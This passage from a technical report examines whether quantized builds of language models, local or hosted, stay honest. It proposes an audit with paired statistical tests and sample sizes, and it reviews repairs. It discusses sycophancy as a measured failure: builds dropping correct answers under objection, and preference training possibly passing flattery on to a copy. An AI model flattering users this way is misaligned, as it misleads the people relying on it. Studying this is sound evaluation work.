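*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) checked whether such files work at all, covering 305 builds in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven builds solved at most six of 164 coding tasks, and all seven were 2- or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion weights. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical tensors, so plain rounding had ruined the models, not file corruption. The library's pages didn't show whether anyone had tested a build, for honesty or anything else.

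Neither study counted how many model cards report an honesty test. NVIDIA publishes Omniscience scores for two 4-bit builds, which come close to such a test but don't show how often the builds guess. Public comparisons between builds mostly measure things other than honesty. For example, *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) ranked 87 builds of one model from seven uploaders by KL divergence, which helps predict how many answers will flip but not whether the new answers are less honest.

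### Hosting companies

Several companies may host the same model at different precisions under one name. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Each endpoint was one provider's version of one model. Some hosts declared no precision, and the others declared precisions from 4 to 16 bits. Prices for a single model differed by up to a factor of thirty.

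*Token Arena* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a set of competition math problems ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% across 19 endpoints. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between price and accuracy, so paying more doesn't reliably get a more accurate copy.

Quantization is only one possible cause of problems with a hosted model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traced many complaints about hosted versions of its Kimi models to wrong sampling settings, but still found widespread differences between hosts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instabilities at the chosen provider as the largest source of evaluation errors.

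Training for low precision may reduce the variation. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared three endpoints for each of two models. GLM 5.2, which third parties had quantized to 4 bits after training, showed signs of damage, including 6% more tokens per problem and answers that ran until they hit the length limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had trained for 4 bits, behaved much more consistently. The study covered only two models, so other differences between them could explain the result.

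A customer can sometimes tell from a model's output that it is an undeclared 4-bit copy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected the substitution with every set of prompts it tried on a model with 4 billion weights, but with only some of them on smaller models. Detecting a difference doesn't show that the copy is worse. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosted versions and found little connection between how far their output had drifted from a trusted reference and how accurately they answered hard science questions. Moonshot publishes a test suite for hosts of its models, but it covers image reading, math and tool use, not honesty.

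It is also unknown whether students distilled from closed models inherit their teachers' calibration, or abstain when they should. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Volunteers also publish models labeled as distilled from closed ones. For example, *llmfit benchmarks* includes a build of Qwen3.5-9B labeled in its name as distilled from Claude 4.6 Opus.

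### An audit for a small team

To find out whether a 4-bit build is as honest as the original, a small team needs the original, the 4-bit build and an 8-bit build of the same model. The 8-bit build is the null, as in Kaya's study, and shows how much results change when the weights barely change.

All three versions should get the same prompts with the same system prompt, sampling settings and software. The team should also check the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, because an audit could easily mistake a template error for quantization damage. Patodiya found two community builds that had no chat template and solved 16 and 18 of 164 coding tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

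The team should score the four properties separately:

| Property | Prompts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Factual questions with known answers | Confidence and whether the answer is right |
| Abstention | Unanswerable questions and similar answerable ones | Whether the model declines, counted separately for each kind |
| Truthfulness | Factual questions, including common misconceptions | Right, wrong or declined |
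| Sycophancy | Questions that every version first answers correctly, followed by an objection | Whether the model abandons its answer |

The sycophancy test also needs some objections that correct a wrong answer. If a build gives more false answers, the team should ask the same questions again in neutral terms to check whether the model has lost the facts.

For outcomes with two values, such as declining or answering, the right paired test is McNemar's. It ignores prompts on which both versions behave the same way and tests whether the flips divide evenly between the two directions. If L prompts flip for the worse and G for the better, then

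z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 117 flips for the worse and 78 for the better, z is 39 divided by the square root of 195, or 2.8.

The team needs a different method for calibration because a calibration score describes a whole set of answers. The team can draw questions at random with replacement, keep both versions' results for each question together, and recalculate the difference in overconfidence or AUROC. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

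If the 8-bit build also shifts, the team should suspect the software or the template first. If only the 4-bit build shifts, a paired test against the 8-bit build would confirm that the two really differ.

The team can also run the same prompts on a hosted model, using the developer's own service as the reference. But a host can switch between versions from one hour to the next, so the team should spread its requests over several days.

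### How many prompts it takes

The number of prompts n depends on the churn c and the smallest shift d that the team wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − d²) / d²

Each prompt counts as +1, −1 or 0, and c − d² is the variance of that number. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d. With 10% of answers flipping and a net shift of 2 points,

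n = 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950

| Churn | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

Several of the studies on compressed models used far fewer prompts. Liu's check for repetitive answers had 30 questions, the sycophancy comparison by Gupta and colleagues had about 36, and most of the truthfulness datasets that von Rad and colleagues used had 100. With 30 prompts and 10% churn, a tester should expect three flips. Even if all three went the same way, chance would produce such a result one time in four. With 100 prompts and ten flips, at least nine would have to go the same way for the result to be statistically significant, which means a net shift of at least 8 points.

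Even a large drop in accuracy can be statistically uncertain in a test of moderate size. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 150 grade-school math problems. Accuracy fell from 64.0% at 8 bits to 55.3% at 4 bits, but the p-value was 0.053.

A team that finds no significant change should publish the confidence interval. If 10% of prompts change result but the overall score stays the same, the interval is about 1.4 percentage points either way with 1,950 prompts. With 100 prompts it is about 6 points either way, wide enough to include a serious loss. Sampling several replies per prompt makes each prompt's result more precise, but it doesn't replace testing more prompts.

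The 1,950 applies to each two-valued score, though one set of questions can serve several scores. If every version answers the same 70% of factual questions correctly, the team needs about 2,800 of them to have 1,950 left for the sycophancy test. Adding 1,950 objections and 1,950 unanswerable questions makes 6,700 replies per version, or about 20,000 for all three. (Testing four properties also raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% level by four would increase the 1,950 to about 2,800.)

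Short replies are cheap to generate. The *Forty Questions* audit made 36,918 calls, mostly for one-word answers, and cost $7.20. Writing good unanswerable questions and grading free-form replies would probably take most of the effort.

### Repairs and their costs

If an audit finds that only the level of confidence has changed, the operator can reset the threshold or fit a temperature on the build itself. This takes only a few hundred questions with known answers.

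A publisher who still has the original weights can quantize them again with different fitting data. At very low precision, using any fitting data at all can matter much more than which text is used. Patodiya's 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of the 164 coding tasks without an importance matrix, 106 with one made from Wikipedia text, and 113 with one made from Python code.

Adding examples of honest behavior to the fitting data is so far mostly a proposal. The closest experiments, which added truthful answers or sentences about stereotypes, had little effect. Anyone who tries it should keep the audit questions out of the fitting data and publish the importance matrix itself, because the text alone may not be enough to reproduce the build. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's matrix from the same text, tiny differences from the original changed 141 of the 335 tensors in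 the finished build.

A more demanding repair trains the quantized model to prefer the original model's replies. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* after noticing that one changed token could derail a whole reply. When they asked a Korean-English model about the circle of fifths, a diagram in music theory, the original called it a "musical" diagram. The 4-bit copy called it a "visual" representation and went on to describe a circle divided into 360 degrees.

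| Version | Probability of "musical" | Probability of "visual" | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 46.1% | 14.9% | 46.6% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 17.4% | 32.4% | 45.1% |
| 4-bit after preference training | 29.5% | 23.0% | 45.0% |

For each prompt, Lee and colleagues generate one reply from the original, y_o, and one from the quantized model, y_q. They treat the original's reply as the better one, so they don't need human ratings. Training then minimizes

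loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_o) / π_q(y_o)) − log(π(y_q) / π_q(y_q))])

Here π is the model in training, π_q is the quantized model before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the original's reply gains probability relative to the quantized model's reply.

Lee and colleagues report better conversation in English and Korean, but they didn't test honesty. If the original flatters users, the training will teach the quantized copy to flatter them too. To target honesty, the training could use prompts on which the original correctly abstains and the copy guesses. In related work, Hua and colleagues later applied preference training to uncertain answers to study bias, but this doesn't establish that the method restores abstention. The training also needs much more computing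 power than resetting a threshold, and someone has to repeat the audit on the new build it produces.

The last option is to use more bits only when the model is unsure. In *Precision on Demand*, Khan and colleagues store each weight in 8 bits and use only the top four to choose the next token. If the probabilities look uncertain, the program repeats that step with all eight.

The first test replayed 36,724 steps of text that the 8-bit version had written. The 4-bit version would have chosen a different token in 3.8% of them. Repeating 15% of the steps caught 78% of these changes when the program chose steps by entropy and 94% when it chose them by margin. In live use on the 150 math problems, the entropy rule repeated 16% of steps and reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the 8-bit version and 55.3% for the 4-bit version. The sample was too small to establish whether the rule's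 accuracy differed from that of either version.

The savings are modest. In this model a 4-bit step reads 72% as much data as an 8-bit step, because the output layer stays at 16 bits. Repeating 16% of the steps brings the total to about 87%. Khan and colleagues calculated these figures for a simulation and measured no actual speedup. They also estimate that another method, in which the 8-bit model checks batches of tokens proposed by the 4-bit one, would read slightly less data and reproduce the 8-bit output exactly. Both methods need the 8-bit weights in memory, so neither helps someone whose computer only has room for a 4-bit file.

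This repair might help with abstention if a close call between "I don't know" and a guess shows up as a small margin at the point where the model chooses. It would not help a copy that has become confidently wrong, and nobody seems to have tested it on honesty.

### Which builds need testing

Every build is worth testing because its bit width doesn't reliably predict its behavior, as Kaya found for refusals, and it can depart from the standard recipe without its name showing this. Broken builds also spread and stay available. Patodiya found the weights of one on four different pages, and Ollama was still serving five of the seven broken files two months after the census.

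One argument against auditing every build is the amount of work involved. Volunteers add thousands of GGUF models a month, and one uploader in oobabooga's comparison had published 26 builds of a single model. Auditing all 26 at 6,700 replies each would take about 174,000 replies, not counting those from the original model.

There is also good evidence that many builds would pass. In most tests, rounding only the weights to 8 bits has barely changed calibration or abstention. The worst 8-bit results came from builds that also rounded activations. Kadadekar found no hidden loss of refusals in GGUF builds at Q4_K_M or higher precision, but did find one in most of the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Good 4-bit builds of larger models usually lose at most a few points on the honesty measures researchers have tried.

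A quick check can identify many of the builds that don't need a full audit, because the net shift can't exceed the churn. If a build gives the same scored result as the original on all 300 prompts in a random sample, its churn on that kind of prompt is probably below 1%, and so is any shift. The sample has to include difficult cases. On prompts near the boundary, even 8-bit builds like Kaya's would fail this check and need the larger test to show that the flips cancel.

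Publishers are better placed than users to audit a build, since one audit serves everyone who downloads it. A short check is enough for most 8-bit builds that round only the weights. The most popular 4-bit build of a model deserves a full audit, as does any build that goes below 4 bits, rounds activations or removes weights. This is practical because, according to Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models account for about half of all downloads on the site. The audit should be ready when the build comes out, because interest in a new model lasts only about six weeks on average.
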